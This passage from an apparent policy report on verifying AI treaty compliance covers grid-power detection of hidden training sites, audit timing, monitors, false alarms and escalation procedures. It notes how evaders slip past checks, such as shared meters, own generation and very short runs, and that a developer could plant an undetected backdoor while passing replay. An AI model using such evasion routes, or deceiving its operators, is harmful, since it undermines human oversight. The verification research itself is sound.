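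Electricity use may reveal small sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts continuously, as much as 20 American households. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts, but most use far less at night than during the day. Among measured buildings averaging at least 50 kilowatts, only 0.8 percent had a load nearly as steady as a training site's, so a site with its own meter would stand out.

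A site that shares a larger customer's meter would not stand out, so inspectors would have to visit a sample of possible hosts. Parshall estimates that a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site in a secret network would, in many scenarios, require about 30,000 visits, roughly the number of workplace safety inspections the United States carries out each year. An encouraging precedent comes from British Columbia, where illegal cannabis growers were stealing electricity at about 4,000 sites of similar size. The utility compared the power entering each branch of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

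The method does not cover sites that generate their own power, and Parshall was considering private evaders. In verification between rival states, the Prover's government could falsify the utility's readings, so the Verifier would need its own meters on the other country's grid.

### When the audit comes too late

Once someone has copied a forbidden model, an audit can identify the violation but cannot retrieve the model. How long the Verifier can wait depends on how long the forbidden run takes.

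If chips, methods and budgets improve quickly, a training run that starts later can overtake one already under way, so developers have a reason not to train for too long. From this, Rahman estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about 4.5 months at current rates of progress. Under a treaty that slowed progress, the limit would be about 740 days. A covert run could be much shorter, but it would need more chips at once, which would make it easier to find.

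An alarm set below the legal limit gives the Verifier time to act. Suppose a run would reach the limit after D days at a steady pace, and the Verifier needs d days to draw a sample, check it and intervene. The alarm has to go off by the time the run has used a fraction

a = 1 − d/D

of the permitted compute.

| Time for the run to reach the limit | Latest alarm if the Verifier needs 30 days | Latest alarm if the Verifier needs 7 days |
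|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 92% of the limit | 98% |
| 4.5 months | 78% | 95% |
| 30 days | Too late | 77% |
| 12 days | Too late | 42% |

This calculation assumes that the Verifier's sampling will detect the run as soon as it crosses the alarm level. In practice, a lower alarm level leaves fewer suspicious records to find, so the Verifier has to check more records. MIRI's proposal leaves a wide margin by banning pretraining runs above 10^24 operations and monitoring runs from 10^22, 1 percent of that limit.

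Rolling audits shorten d. The Prover freezes its log every day or week, and the Verifier immediately draws a sample instead of waiting for an annual inspection. According to Baker and colleagues, making checks several times faster takes about that many times more resources. Sampling 3,200 new records every month requires 38,400 replays a year, while doing so weekly requires 166,400. Beyond a certain point, faster checks help little, because asking for an explanation and deciding how to respond would still take days.

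A live monitor could help the Verifier decide which records to check first. Kimpson's current monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted inference, with a typical delay of three seconds. The Verifier could then challenge the records from that chip and hour the same day. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm gives only a rough estimate of the rate, but at that rate 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour.

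Audits will not stop a very short violation, however they are scheduled. At six seconds a step, 100 steps of forbidden training on a frontier-sized cluster take ten minutes, so only deterrence or hardware that blocks the work could prevent such a violation.

Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one closely watched data center, so that if a late audit found a violation, the parties could still delete or lock up the model. This would work for a data center with reliable guards and network taps, but not for a hidden one.

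### Fault, bug or cheating

Even a small rate of honest errors produces many false alarms. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of jobs a day. Suppose it makes two million checks a day, and one honest record in 100,000 fails because of a faulty chip or a software bug. That gives 20 false alarms a day, or 7,300 a year. If the Prover also falsifies one record in a million, the checks will find two of those a day. A Verifier that treated every mismatch as a treaty violation would then be wrong ten times out of 11.

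Frequent hardware failures are normal in large clusters. Rahman cites Meta's report of 419 hardware failures during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. Cankaya wants the parties to test the whole system before relying on it, so they know which false alarms to expect and what causes them. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

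Baker and colleagues list increasingly forceful responses to an unclear finding. With a repeat test added at the start, they could form the following procedure:

1. **Repeat the test.** Other computers replay the same record. If the new result matches the log, the first audit computer probably made the error. If it differs from the log again, the fault lies in the record or in the settings declared for the replay.
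2. **Ask for an explanation.** The Prover supplies its maintenance and error logs. In arms control, permanent commissions of experts from both sides have handled such questions.
3. **Check nearby records and inspect the hardware.** The Verifier samples more work from the same chip, period and customer. A faulty chip should also cause errors in unrelated jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency responds to some unclear findings by counting a facility's nuclear material again, which is slow and expensive.
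4. **Widen the disclosure.** The tests may report more than a pass or fail. If that is not enough, people may read the records, starting with the Prover's own employees and ending, if necessary, with the Verifier's inspectors.
5. **Pause the chips.** In an extreme case, the Prover switches off some or all of its clusters until the investigation ends.

Most cases have to end early because each later step burdens the Prover more. If each of the first three steps settled nine out of ten honest mismatches, about seven of the 7,300 would still reach the fourth, where the Prover begins to lose secrets. War on the Rocks describes this as a general problem with verifying AI agreements, since each additional assurance may expose valuable information, but protecting that information leaves doubts.

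The Verifier can also learn from the number of mismatches. If honest errors are independent and average 7,300 a year, the yearly total should usually fall within about 170 of that average. An extra 300 would be suspicious, even if each mismatch looked like a hardware fault. This test works only if the parties know the honest error rate precisely, and a new kind of chip or a software update could change that rate. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for repeated unclear findings, so that a Prover cannot disguise a large violation as a series of small accidents.

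Once the parties agree that someone cheated, they still have to establish who did. A cloud company may blame a customer, and a government may blame a company. Baker and colleagues would require cloud companies and host governments to report violations they could reasonably have noticed before a foreign Verifier did. Failure to report would suggest that they were involved. This rule gives the parties a starting point for assigning blame, but it could also implicate a company that missed the violation through carelessness.

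### A verified model can still be dangerous

A passed training audit shows that the declared code and data produced the model, but not how the model will behave. An honest developer can train a model exactly as declared and still get one that helps users build weapons or deceives its operators. Cankaya makes a similar distinction between checking that a computation is accurate and checking that it complies with the rules. Cankaya and colleagues propose a network tap that checks only whether undeclared work took place, and they leave compliance with the rules to other tests.

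Deciding whether a model belongs on an approved list requires tests of its abilities and behavior, and Scher and Thiergart warn that such tests are still immature. Even if both sides were certain they were testing the right model on secure computers, they might be unable to establish the properties they cared about most. Cankaya lists detecting backdoors as an open problem. A developer could plant one using harmless-looking data, log every example truthfully, and pass the replay.

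A rule may also fail to prevent the harm it was written for. Baker and colleagues give two examples, a limit on training operations and a maximum benchmark score, neither of which fully captures a goal such as preventing dangerous abilities. Compute limits also weaken with time. By Rahman's figures, training methods become about three times as efficient each year. After two years at that rate, a run just under 10^25 operations could produce a model that would originally have taken nine times as much compute. An auditor would correctly report that the developer had obeyed the limit, so the parties would have to keep revising it.

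Audits make safety tests more useful. If a developer shows regulators a cautious model but serves customers a different one, regulators learn little from the tests about the model in use. Auditors can use commitments to the weights and replays of sampled requests to show that customers are getting the tested model, but regulators still have to choose tests that would reveal the danger.
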